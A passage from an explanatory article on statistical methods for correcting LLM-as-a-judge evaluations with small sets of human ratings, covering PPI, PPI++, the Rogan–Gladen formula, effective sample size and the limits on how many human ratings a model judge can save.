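Omar and colleagues then tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model can handle every format, so there were 201 pairs of model and dataset. With the default prompt, which included an instruction to reason step by step, 71 pairs passed, or 35%. With the best prompt for each model, 95 passed, or 47%. The second figure is probably slightly too high, because trying several prompts on the same ratings gives a model extra chances to pass. A developer can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of items and running the test on another.

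Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt. GPT-5.6 Luna passed on 9 of 17, and GPT-5.6 Terra and the much smaller Gemma 3 12B each passed on 8 of 17. The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

Whether a judge passed the test depended more on the dataset than on the model or the prompt, so a good result on one task is weak evidence about another. Every judge passed the test on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed it on four other datasets, including one about persuasion and one about loneliness. On the loneliness dataset, the human panel's alpha was 0.90, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered it to 0.57.

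In the 71 passes with the default prompt, the judge raised the panel's agreement 49 times and lowered it 12 times, but by an amount within the margin. In four other cases, average agreement stayed the same or rose, but the judge failed because the results varied too much between repetitions.

About 100 items are often enough. For each judge that passed with 300 items, the researchers looked for the smallest number with which it would still have passed. For the typical judge, this was 111 items on average. At three ratings per item, that is about 330 human ratings. The figure leaves out judges that failed with 300 items, some of which might have passed with more.

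### Minority groups and new kinds of output

A judge can pass the test by agreeing with the majority. In simulations where a larger and a smaller group of raters held different views, judges that followed the larger group passed at high rates. Omar and colleagues tested for this in real chatbot safety ratings collected by Aroyo and colleagues. Four judges passed when the panels came from all the raters: GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 3 12B. When the researchers repeated the test within each of 13 groups, divided by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latino raters.

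A judge that has to pass 13 tests is more likely to fail one by chance, so these failures don't prove that the three models misjudge what Latino raters think. But a developer who tested only the whole pool would not have known that evidence for this group was missing. Testing each group requires at least three ratings per item from that group, which is hard to get for groups that developers already struggle to recruit.

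Developers who want to preserve disagreement can use a different version of the test, in which a judge also fails if it raises agreement by more than the margin. This is because a panel that agrees more than people do has lost some of the variety in their ratings.

A pass also applies only to the kind of output and the question that the developer tested. Calderon and colleagues found that, within a single dataset of skin lesion photographs, every model they tested passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape. If the health chatbot starts giving longer answers or covering new topics, the developer would have to collect new human ratings and run the test again.

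### When people barely agree, or agree on the wrong answer

AltRA-Test's margin grows as human agreement falls, so a poor judge can pass when people hardly agree. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random sometimes passed when the human alpha was below 0.1, but never when it was above. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of people's preferences between AI outputs fell below this threshold. In those datasets, replacing a human rating with a model's may make little difference, but only because the people hardly agreed with each other in the first place.

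The test also can't detect a mistake that the judge shares with the raters. If both prefer a confident but wrong answer to a correct one, they will agree, and the judge will pass the test.

Finally, a judge that passes can still give a badly wrong average. Suppose 70% of replies are acceptable and each rater mislabels 15% of replies at random. On average, the raters will accept 64% of all replies. A judge that accepts every acceptable reply and a third of the unacceptable ones will accept 80% overall, which is 16 points above the raters' figure and ten above the true one. But this judge makes fewer errors than a typical rater, so replacing one of three human ratings with the judge's raises alpha from 0.447 to 0.455, and with enough items the judge would pass.

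## How can a few human ratings correct many simulated ones?

A developer can correct a judge's average by having people rate a small random sample of the outputs and measuring how far the judge's ratings differ from theirs. Several formulas can make this correction. They all give valid confidence intervals if the sample is random and reasonably large, but some intervals are much wider than others.

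Suppose a judge has rated 10,000 of the health chatbot's replies and accepted 80% of them. The developer draws another 200 replies at random from the same conversations, and both people and the judge rate them. These 200 replies, which have both human and simulated ratings, are the calibration set. People accept 140 of them and the judge accepts 156, including 133 that people also accept.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
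|---|---|---|---|
| People accept | 133 | 7 | 140 |
| People reject | 23 | 37 | 60 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

### Why the judge's average is biased

A judge's sensitivity is the share of acceptable replies that it accepts, here 133/140, or 0.95. Its specificity is the share of unacceptable replies that it rejects, here 37/60, or 0.617. Youden's J is the sum of the two, minus one, here 0.567. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts unacceptable replies at the same rate as acceptable ones.

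If θ is the true share of acceptable replies, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity, the judge's expected acceptance rate is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta) = (1-q_0) + J\theta$$

With the rates above, the judge would accept 55% of replies if 30% were acceptable, 78% if 70% were, and 89% if 90% were. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that an imperfect judge overstates quality when the true share of acceptable replies is below a certain point, about 88% for this judge, and understates it above that point. The judge also understates changes, since a 10-point rise in the true share raises its acceptance rate by only 5.7 points.

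More simulated ratings only bring the average closer to p, which is the wrong number.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues, subtracts the judge's average error on the calibration set from its average on the large set:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \bar{s}_N - (\bar{s}_n - \bar{h}_n)$$

Here $\bar{s}_N$ is the average simulated rating on the N = 10,000 replies, and $\bar{s}_n$ and $\bar{h}_n$ are the average simulated and human ratings on the n = 200 replies that people also rated. The judge accepted 78% of the 200 and people accepted 70%, so its average error is 8 points. With $\bar{s}_N$ = 0.80, the estimate is 0.80 − 0.08, or 0.72.

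The correction works because both sets are drawn at random from the same pool of replies. Over many repetitions, both of the judge's averages would centre on p and the human average would centre on θ, so the judge's bias cancels out whatever its size. The developer doesn't need to know how the judge makes mistakes, and the same formula works for scores from 1 to 5. Survey statisticians already used this formula, which they called the "difference estimator".

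However, the 200 replies give only a rough measure of the judge's error. If the judge's ratings correlate only weakly with people's, subtracting them adds noise. For example, if the judge accepted 78% of replies at random, the 95% interval would be ±8.6 points, compared with ±6.4 points for the human ratings alone.

### PPI++ and its weight

To prevent this loss, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, give the simulated ratings a weight, λ:

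$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar{h}_n + \lambda(\bar{s}_N - \bar{s}_n)$$

A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 gives the human average. Any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased, because the judge's two averages have the same expected value and their difference is zero on average. The developer can therefore choose the weight that makes the variance smallest. For a human rating h and a simulated rating s, the variance is

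$$\frac{\text{Var}(h) + \lambda^2\text{Var}(s) - 2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(h,s)}{n} + \frac{\lambda^2\text{Var}(s)}{N}$$

which is smallest at

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(h,s)}{(1+n/N)\,\text{Var}(s)}$$

The covariance, Cov(h, s), measures how far human and simulated ratings rise and fall together. For yes-or-no ratings, it is the share of replies that both accept minus the product of their acceptance rates, here 0.665 − 0.70 × 0.78, or 0.119. The variance of the judge's ratings on the 200 replies is 0.78 × 0.22, or 0.172. The best weight is then about 0.68, and the estimate is 0.70 + 0.68 × 0.02, or 0.714. (The formula in *PPI++* takes the judge's variance from all 10,200 replies, which gives a weight of 0.73 and an estimate of 0.715.)

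If the judge's ratings are useless, the best weight is close to zero and the estimate is nearly the human average. In the paper's simulations, the weighted estimate was essentially never worse than either ordinary PPI or human ratings alone. The variance formula also shows that, with a very large N, ordinary PPI has a lower variance than human ratings alone only if the best weight is above one half.

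### The Rogan–Gladen formula

Another approach is to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity and solve the equation for p to get θ:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{RG}} = \frac{\hat{p} - (1-\hat{q}_0)}{\hat{J}}$$

Here p̂ is the judge's acceptance rate on the large set, and q̂₀ and Ĵ are its specificity and Youden's J measured on the calibration set. The estimate is (0.80 − 0.383)/0.567, or 0.735.

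Rogan and Gladen published this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). They wanted to estimate how common a disease is from a test that misses some cases and gives false alarms. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the formula fails when J is zero, because such a test gives the same share of positive results however common the disease is. When J is only a little above zero, dividing by it magnifies every error in the other figures. For ratings with more than two categories, Lee and colleagues replace sensitivity and specificity with a table of how often the judge gives each rating for each human rating.

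### Why the three answers differ

The judge accepted 80% of the large set and 78% of the calibration set. Each formula adds a multiple of this two-point gap to the human average of 70%. The multiple is 0.68 for PPI++, 1 for PPI, and 1.76 (1/J) for Rogan–Gladen.

PPI adds the full two-point gap. The Rogan–Gladen formula adds 3.5 points, because the judge's rate rises by only 0.57 points for each point of real improvement, and the large set would have to be that much better to raise the judge's rate by two points. PPI++ adds the amount by which people's acceptance rate would be expected to rise when the judge's rises by two points. People accept 85% of the replies that the judge accepts and 16% of those it rejects, a difference of 69 points, so the expected rise is about 1.4 points.

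If both sets are random samples of the same replies, chance could easily produce a two-point gap, and the PPI++ prediction makes the best use of it. All three estimates approach the same true value as both samples grow.

### Intervals that count both samples

The judge's average on the large set and its measured error on the calibration set are both uncertain. The 95% interval for PPI adds the two variances:

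$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(s-h)}{n} + \frac{\text{Var}(s)}{N}}$$

On the 200 replies, the judge's rating minus the human one is 1 for 23 replies, −1 for seven and 0 for the rest, which gives a variance of 0.144. The terms under the square root are 0.144/200 and 0.16/10,000, so 98% of the estimate's variance comes from the 200 replies. The interval extends 5.3 points either side of the estimate, and running the judge on a billion more replies would leave it at about 5.3. A developer who left out the calibration set would report an interval of 0.8 points either side.

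The variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate has three parts, for the judge's acceptance rate, its specificity and its sensitivity:

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{n_0} + \frac{\theta^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{n_1}\right]$$

Here n₀ is the number of calibration replies that people rejected (60) and n₁ is the number they accepted (140). The interval extends 7.5 points either side, but would extend only 1.4 points if the developer treated sensitivity and specificity as known. Several standard intervals in medical statistics treat them as known, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. Rogan and Gladen's interval accounts for the uncertainty in estimating them, but performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. Lee and colleagues use a later version that adds one imaginary success and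 one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate. In this example, that version gives an interval of 65.9% to 81.3%, almost the same as the simple formula's.

| Method | Multiple of the gap | Estimate | 95% interval | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | 0 | 70.0% | 63.6% to 76.4% | 12.7 |
| PPI++ | 0.68 | 71.4% | 66.4% to 76.3% | 10.0 |
| PPI | 1 | 72.0% | 66.7% to 77.3% | 10.6 |
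| Rogan–Gladen | 1.76 | 73.5% | 66.0% to 81.1% | 15.1 |

With this judge, the Rogan–Gladen interval is wider than the interval from the human ratings alone, so the developer would have been better off ignoring the 10,000 simulated ratings than correcting them this way.

### Tests of bias and interval width

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. It rated 1,000 items that had no human ratings and another 200 that did. Confidence intervals around the judge's uncorrected average almost never contained the true value, θ, except at a few values of θ where the bias was small. The corrected intervals contained θ close to 95% of the time at all 21 values tested.

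The researchers then used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate how often each of six older chatbots won its comparisons on Chatbot Arena, using a random 10% of the human votes for calibration. The intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, so they were valid, but they were not very precise, at 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

The Rogan–Gladen formula is therefore worth using only with a fairly accurate judge. Lee and colleagues' result for large calibration sets implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both before the formula can have a lower variance than the same number of human ratings alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6, which is weaker than the leading models of late 2026, was among the closest. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another set of chatbot comparisons.

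They also found that changing the mix of acceptable and unacceptable replies in the calibration set can narrow the interval. For the health chatbot, their rule gives about 80 unacceptable and 120 acceptable replies instead of 60 and 140, which would narrow the interval only slightly, from 7.5 to 7.2 points on either side. The developer also can't know in advance which replies people will reject.

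Chen, Lu and colleagues compared these corrections in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). They proved that, with large samples, PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. PPI++ does at least as well as PPI and, for yes-or-no ratings, reaches the lowest variance possible with this information.

In their simulations, 20, 100 or 200 of 2,000 items had human ratings, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity ranged from 0.6 to 0.8. All the corrected intervals had at least roughly the intended coverage. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI's. With both at 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. The Rogan–Gladen estimate was also noticeably biased with only 20 human ratings, because the formula divides by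 a very uncertain estimate of J.

The ranking was the same on real votes from Chatbot Arena. Chen and colleagues estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used a tenth of the votes, 41 to 49 per comparison, for calibration and repeated the random split 1,000 times. They aimed for intervals with 90% coverage.

| Method | Coverage | Average width in points |
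|---|---|---|
| Judge's uncorrected average | From 0% to nearly 100% | Not comparable |
| PPI++ | About 90% | 27 to 30 |
| PPI | Slightly above 90% | 35 to 44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 76 to 96 |

An interval 96 points wide is almost certain to contain the true value simply because it is so wide. Both judges were poor at this task, with values of J between 0.14 and 0.46. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give intervals about 23 to 26 points wide, so even PPI++ seems not to have reduced the number of human votes needed. These results don't show how many votes a better judge could save.

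### Learning what each simulated rating means

PPI++ multiplies every simulated rating by the same weight. That is enough for yes-or-no ratings, but a judge's scores can relate to people's in a more complicated way. For example, if a judge gives a 2 to replies that people think are poor and a 3 to replies they think are excellent, the step from 2 to 3 reflects a much larger difference in human ratings than the step from 1 to 2.

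Ji, Lei and Zrnic's recalibrated PPI, or RePPI, learns the expected human rating for each simulated rating. They describe it in *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025). If m(s) is the expected human rating when the simulated rating is s, the estimate with a perfectly known m is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{\text{all items}} m(s_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human-rated}}\bigl(h_i - m(s_i)\bigr)$$

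The first part averages the translated ratings over all items. The second part uses the human ratings to correct any remaining error. For the health chatbot, an accepted reply counts as 133/156, or 0.853, and a rejected one as 7/44, or 0.159. The average over all 10,200 replies is 0.714, the same as with PPI++, because there are only two possible ratings and a straight line can pass through any two points.

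The methods can perform differently when the judge gives more than two scores. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge that sorted items into categories 1, 2 and 3. They set the true average quality of the first two categories to 1 and 2, and varied the third from 3 to 9. When the third average was 3, PPI, PPI++ and the methods that learned the relationship between the judge's scores and true quality gave equally wide intervals. As the third average rose, all of them kept their coverage, but the methods that could learn a curve or a separate value for each category gave the narrowest intervals.

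The translation can also use other information about an item. If the judge is too lenient only with long replies, the developer can include length, so that a 3 from the judge translates to a lower score for a long reply than for a short one.

A flexible model can memorise quirks of the calibration set, which would make the judge's errors look smaller than they are. Ji and colleagues therefore split the human-rated items into three parts. They use one part to make a preliminary estimate, another to fit the model that relates simulated ratings to human ones, and the third to set a weight like λ and compute the corrected estimate. They then rotate the parts through these roles and average the three results, a procedure called cross-fitting.

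With large samples, the result is never less precise than human ratings alone, even if the model learns the wrong relationship. If it learns the right one, no other PPI-family weighting of the simulated ratings has lower variance. These guarantees are of little use for a calibration set of 200, where each part has only about 67 items from which to learn a curve.

### Testing whether a system meets a limit

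Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether a system's failure rate is below a set limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this. The test converts the limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the judge's rejection rate, then lowers this second limit to allow for uncertainty about the judge.

Suppose the health chatbot can be released only if fewer than 35% of its replies are unacceptable. If exactly 35% were unacceptable, the judge would reject 0.617 × 0.35 + 0.05 × 0.65, or 24.8%, of replies. If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, the chatbot would pass with a rejection rate below 24.1%, with a 5% risk of approving a chatbot at the limit. Because the error rates are estimated from only 200 replies, the cut-off falls to 20.7%. The judge rejected 20% of the large set, so the chatbot just passes.

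It was lucky to pass, because by the researchers' formulas a chatbot with a true failure rate of 30% would pass this test about 30% of the time. The same chatbot would pass a test based on the 200 human ratings alone about 43% of the time, and it would almost always pass if the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly.

Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate those rates the "oracle gap". They found it in experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety, mostly with small Llama models as judges. Tests based on PPI usually approved more of the systems that deserved to pass than the researchers' own test did, but fewer than a test with known error rates. But the researchers' test shows the developer which of the judge's two error rates is causing the difficulty. They also warn against using the same human ratings to choose the judge and then to calibrate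 it, because this raises the risk of approving a bad system.

### Bounds on the judge's error rates

A developer with partial knowledge of the error rates could close part of this gap. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) does this with constrained maximum likelihood. Ordinary maximum likelihood finds the values of θ, sensitivity and specificity that make the observed counts in both sets most probable. Chen and colleagues showed that, for yes-or-no ratings, this is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples. The constrained version restricts sensitivity and specificity to set ranges.

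By default, the ranges come from the calibration set. Each is a 75% credible interval, which has a 75% probability of containing the true rate, given the data and a starting assumption that all rates are equally likely. For the health chatbot's judge, the ranges are about 92% to 96% for sensitivity and 54% to 68% for specificity. Without constraints, the best-fitting values are 95.5% and 58.8%. Both are inside the ranges, so the estimate stays at 0.714. The constraints change the estimate only when the unconstrained best fit falls outside the ranges.

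Over many samples, the researchers found modest gains. On a set of toxic comments and a set of chatbot safety ratings, the constraints lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, which reduces the typical error by up to about 5%. Splitting the items into groups by the judge's confidence, with separate ranges for each group, lowered the mean squared error by up to about 23% on the toxic comments and 30% on the safety ratings. The gains were largest when there were few human ratings. The judges were Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, both much weaker than current models.

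In exchange, the developer accepts some bias. Suppose the judge's specificity is really 0.70 but the developer fixes it at 0.617. If 70% of replies are acceptable, a correction that uses 0.617 will settle at about 66%, however many replies the judge rates. Shen and colleagues prove that wrong fixed values cause a lasting bias of this kind, while the gain in precision shrinks as the samples grow. The unconstrained method is therefore more accurate with enough data. When failures are rare, nearly all replies are acceptable, so the most damaging mistake is a wrong figure for how often the judge rejects acceptable replies.

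Ranges taken from the data reduce this risk because they narrow as human ratings accumulate. But the same human ratings then both set the ranges and produce the estimate, and the researchers' proofs do not cover this case.

### Ratings missing completely at random

The comparisons between these methods assume that human ratings are missing completely at random, meaning that whether a reply gets a human rating doesn't depend on what people would think of it or how the judge rated it. PPI needs this assumption for the judge's 8-point error on the 200 replies to be a fair estimate of its error on the other 10,000. The Rogan–Gladen formula needs a weaker assumption. Lee and colleagues show that it still works if the calibration set has a different share of acceptable replies, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets.

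A developer can meet the assumption by choosing replies with a random number generator and getting a human rating for every reply chosen. If raters skip the replies they find distressing, the 8-point correction will reflect only the replies people were willing to rate, even though the original selection was random.

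## How many human ratings can a simulated rater save?

The saving depends on the correlation between simulated and human ratings. With a correlation of 0.6, 100 human ratings supplemented by simulated ones are worth as much as 156 human ratings alone, and adding more simulated ratings can't raise that figure. If the simulated rater is no more reliable than the system it rates, it can at most double the value of a random sample of human ratings.

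### The effective sample size

With unlimited simulated ratings, the last term of the PPI++ variance disappears and the best weight becomes Cov(h, s)/Var(s). The variance of the estimate is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(h)-\frac{\text{Cov}(h,s)^2}{\text{Var}(s)}\right)=\frac{\text{Var}(h)}{n}\,(1-\rho^2)$$

where ρ is the correlation. Human ratings alone have a variance of Var(h)/n, so the simulated ratings make n human ratings worth

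$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

The squared correlation between human and simulated ratings is the share of the variation in human ratings that a linear prediction from the simulated ratings can explain. Unlimited simulated ratings remove the sampling error that comes from this share of the variation, but only more human ratings can reduce the remaining error.

| Correlation | What 100 human ratings are worth | Human ratings saved | Reduction in interval width |
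|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 123 | 18% | 10% |
| 0.60 | 156 | 36% | 20% |
| 0.71 | 200 | 50% | 29% |
| 0.80 | 278 | 64% | 40% |
| 0.90 | 526 | 81% | 56% |
| 0.95 | 1,026 | 90% | 69% |

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when ratings are yes or no and people rate randomly chosen items, no unbiased estimate based only on the human and simulated ratings can save more human ratings.

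When most replies are acceptable, a judge can have a high rate of agreement with people even if its ratings are too weakly correlated with theirs to be useful. Youden's J is a better guide than the agreement rate, because ρ² cannot exceed J for a judge that does better than chance. Such a judge therefore needs a J of at least 0.5 to double the value of the human ratings.

### Limited simulated ratings and an estimated weight

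With N simulated ratings instead of an unlimited number, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1-\rho^2\,\frac{N}{N+n}}$$

The health chatbot's judge gives ratings that have a correlation of 0.63 with human ratings. With another 200 simulated ratings, the developer's 200 human ratings give an estimate as precise as 249 human ratings alone would. That figure rises to 297 with 1,000 simulated ratings, 325 with 10,000 and 330 with an unlimited number. To match the precision of 800 human ratings, the developer would still have to pay for about 500.

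These figures assume that the developer knows the best weight, λ, but in practice the developer estimates it from the same human ratings, which adds some noise. For bell-shaped scores and unlimited simulated ratings, a standard result is that the correction helps on average only if ρ² is greater than 1/(n − 2). The correlation must therefore exceed 0.24 with 20 human ratings, or 0.07 with 200. Xu and Sun (2026) also warn in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* that an estimated weight does not guarantee an improvement over human ratings alone. Their simulations included a predictor with a correlation of only about 0.03.

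### Why a weak judge can at most double the data

Dorner and colleagues' main theorem compares the share of a system's outputs that people accept, θ, with the share on which the judge agrees with people. If the agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than θ, then ρ² is at most one half, and n human ratings combined with the judge's ratings are worth at most 2n human ratings alone. For example, this limit would apply if people accepted 90% of a system's outputs and the judge agreed with them 88% of the time.

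The proof for a judge's yes-or-no ratings can go as follows:

1. Replace each of the judge's ratings with m, the share of outputs with that rating that people accept. For the health chatbot, m is 0.85 for replies the judge accepts and 0.16 for those it rejects.
2. Using m to predict the human rating gives an average squared error of m(1 − m). A random guess that is "yes" with probability m would differ from the human rating with probability 2m(1 − m), which is exactly twice as large.
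3. If the judge is wrong at least as often as the system fails, these random guesses are too. They are therefore wrong at least 1 − θ of the time, and the average squared error from step 2 is at least (1 − θ)/2.
4. The variance of the human ratings is θ(1 − θ). Dividing the squared error by this variance shows that the judge leaves at least 1/(2θ) of the variation unexplained. Since θ cannot exceed 1, this is at least one half.

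Step 4 also shows that the human ratings are worth at most 2θ times their number, which is a stricter limit. It is 1.8 for a system with 90% acceptable outputs and 1.4 for one with 70%. A good system has few failures, and a judge that makes just as many errors can't reliably detect those failures.

The gain is even smaller if the judge fails every question that the system fails. On questions with two options, both then choose the same wrong answer, so the judge marks all the system's mistakes as correct. Dorner and colleagues prove that such a judge makes 100 human ratings worth at most 112.5.

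### What the experiments found

The researchers calculated the largest possible gain on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions covering 57 subjects. GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B acted as judges by answering the questions themselves and marking a system correct if its answer matched theirs. The gain exceeded a factor of two only when the system being judged was Llama 2 7B, which was much weaker than the judges. The gain was often far below two, even when the judge was somewhat better than the system.

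On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts nearly doubled the value of the human votes for some systems but did not fully double it for any. On TruthfulQA, another set of questions, the gain stayed below a factor of two even when the strongest model tested judged the weakest. All these models are far behind those of late 2026, but the theorem applies to any judge that meets its conditions.

Using Llama 3.1 405B's answer probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the gain for every system tested. The gain slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

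### When the limit applies

The limit matters most for newly released models, which are often better than the available judges. It may not apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, when developers have enough data to train a specialised judge, or when the system being evaluated is a small, cheap model. If the judge makes only a fraction ε as many errors as the system, the limit rises from 2 to 2/ε.

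The gain can be small even when a judge escapes the limit. The health chatbot's judge disagrees with people on 15% of replies, and the chatbot fails on 30%, so ε is 0.5. The limit is then 4, but the actual gain is 1.65.

The limit can also apply when the judge is a much stronger model than the system, because it depends on the judge's agreement rate and the system's acceptance rate rather than on general ability. If people accept 97% of a chatbot's replies, the judge has to agree with them more than 97% of the time to avoid the limit, and two people seldom agree that often on matters of taste.

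### When human ratings alone are more precise

PPI++ with the best weight never does worse than human ratings alone, but the Rogan–Gladen formula can. Lee and colleagues worked out when the formula does worse, assuming unlimited simulated ratings and a large calibration set. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the formula beats human ratings only when the true share of acceptable outputs is between 17% and 83%. If both are 95%, the range is 6% to 94%. A safety test in which 98% of replies are acceptable would be outside both ranges.

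The variance formulas show that this boundary is also at ρ² = 1/2. With Rogan–Gladen, n human ratings are worth

$$n\,\frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}=\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}-n$$

This is exactly n fewer than with PPI++. At a correlation of 0.6, for example, Rogan–Gladen with 100 human ratings is only as precise as 56 human ratings alone. The gap arises because Rogan–Gladen uses the human ratings only to measure the judge's errors, while PPI++ also uses them as direct evidence of quality. A judge within Dorner and colleagues' limit can therefore never make Rogan–Gladen more precise than human ratings alone. The seven judges that failed Lee and colleagues' test on Chatbot Arena could still have made estimates slightly more precise with PPI++.

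### Choosing which items people rate

The factor-of-two limit assumes that people rate a random sample. A developer could instead send people more of the replies on which the judge is likely to be wrong. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give every item some chance of a human rating, with a higher chance where the model is less certain. The estimate then weights each correction by the inverse of that chance:

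$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(s_i+\frac{r_i}{\pi_i}(h_i-s_i)\right)$$

Here πᵢ is the chance that a person rates item i, and rᵢ is 1 if someone does and 0 otherwise. The weighting keeps the estimate unbiased even though people see an unrepresentative set of items.

Suppose a judge is unsure about 2,000 of 10,000 replies and wrong on 40% of them, but wrong on only 5% of the other 8,000. With about 200 human ratings available, the best plan gives each reply the judge is unsure about a 4.1% chance of being rated and each of the others a 1.5% chance. The 200 ratings are then as useful as about 260 ratings of randomly chosen replies, if both sets are used to correct the judge's ratings in the same way.

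The plan backfires if the judge's uncertainty is misleading. If the judge were wrong on 12% of the replies in each group, the same plan would make the 200 ratings worth only about 170. Each error found among the "confident" replies would count for 68 replies, so a few more or fewer errors there would shift the estimate a lot.

Zrnic and Candès report saving over 80% of human labels in some experiments. They compare against methods that use only human labels, so part of the saving comes from the predictions rather than from choosing which items humans label. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) finds that poor uncertainty scores can produce noisy estimates and wide intervals, and develops a version of the method that is less sensitive to them. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026)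 addresses the same weakness by learning from data how to convert uncertainty scores into each item's probability of getting a human label.

A developer may also have several model judges with different prices. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses which models rate each item and sets the probability that a person rates it, all within one budget.

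### Keeping only the reliable simulated ratings

Xu and Sun's filtered PPI leaves the human sample random but uses the judge's ratings only on items where they are likely to be informative. A judge's overall correlation can be low because its ratings follow people's on some items and run against them on others. The filtered estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\bar h_n+\lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{large set}} s_i k_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human-rated}} s_i k_i\right)$$

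where kᵢ is 1 for items that pass the filter and 0 for the rest. For a fixed filter, the estimate is unbiased because the same rule applies to both sets. All the human ratings still count towards the average, including those on items that fail the filter.

One of Xu and Sun's simulations has four equally common kinds of item, with average human scores of −2, −1, 5 and 10. The predictor gives them 1, 1, −5 and 3, so its correlation with the human scores is almost zero. The last kind is the only one whose human average and prediction are on the same side of their overall means. If the filter keeps only that kind, the correlation rises to 0.82, and 100 human ratings are worth 300 by the formula above.

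The researchers also tested the method on about 55,000 human comparisons of chatbot responses, of which 39,716 were not ties. GPT-5.2 chose the same winner as the human voter in 68.34% of those. They then estimated how often GPT-4-1106-Preview, an older model, beat its opponents. In the 5,360 comparisons involving that model, GPT-5.2 agreed with people 72.05% of the time, but the correlation between its ratings and theirs was only 0.1822. Always picking GPT-4-1106-Preview would have matched people more often, because it won 76% of the time.

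The effective-sample-size formula shows that, at a correlation of 0.1822, adding simulated votes makes 500 human votes worth at most 517. PPI++ indeed did only slightly better than human votes alone. Xu and Sun built their filter by training a simple classifier to predict from the text whether GPT-5.2 would agree with the human voter. They tested samples of 100 to 500 human votes with 1,000 or 2,000 simulated ones, and repeated each test 1,000 times. Filtered PPI had a clearly lower mean squared error than human votes alone, PPI or PPI++ in every setting.

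This does not contradict Dorner and colleagues' proof that PPI++ is optimal, which covers only methods that ignore the content of the items. But the classifier needs human votes to learn from, and a developer would have to count those votes against the ratings saved. Some of the gain may also come from the text rather than from GPT-5.2's verdicts. In the simulation with four kinds of item, the kind alone predicts human scores far better than the filtered predictions do. A fairer test would therefore compare filtered PPI with a model that predicts human votes directly from the text.

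## What goes wrong when the human-rated sample is biased?

If the human ratings come from the wrong mix of people or outputs, the usual corrections estimate the model judge's errors for that mix instead of the target population, and their confidence intervals can miss the true value almost every time. Weighting the human ratings can fix this when the developer knows how the sample differs from the target population. The Rogan–Gladen formula can stay accurate when the share of good outputs changes, but neither method can supply the opinions of people who never took part.

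### Four departures from random sampling

Covariate shift means that the source sample and the target population contain different mixes of raters or outputs, but the same kind of rater would rate the same kind of output the same way in both. The health chatbot has this problem because its raters are young and its users are older. It would also have it if the rated conversations were mostly about colds while users mostly asked about medicines.

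Selection bias arises when the chance that someone completes a rating depends on who they are or what they are rating. Guerdan and colleagues give an example in their work on doubly robust estimation, where busy doctors skip complicated replies that medical students have time to rate. In PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, 104 of 1,500 participants filled in a background survey but never rated anything.

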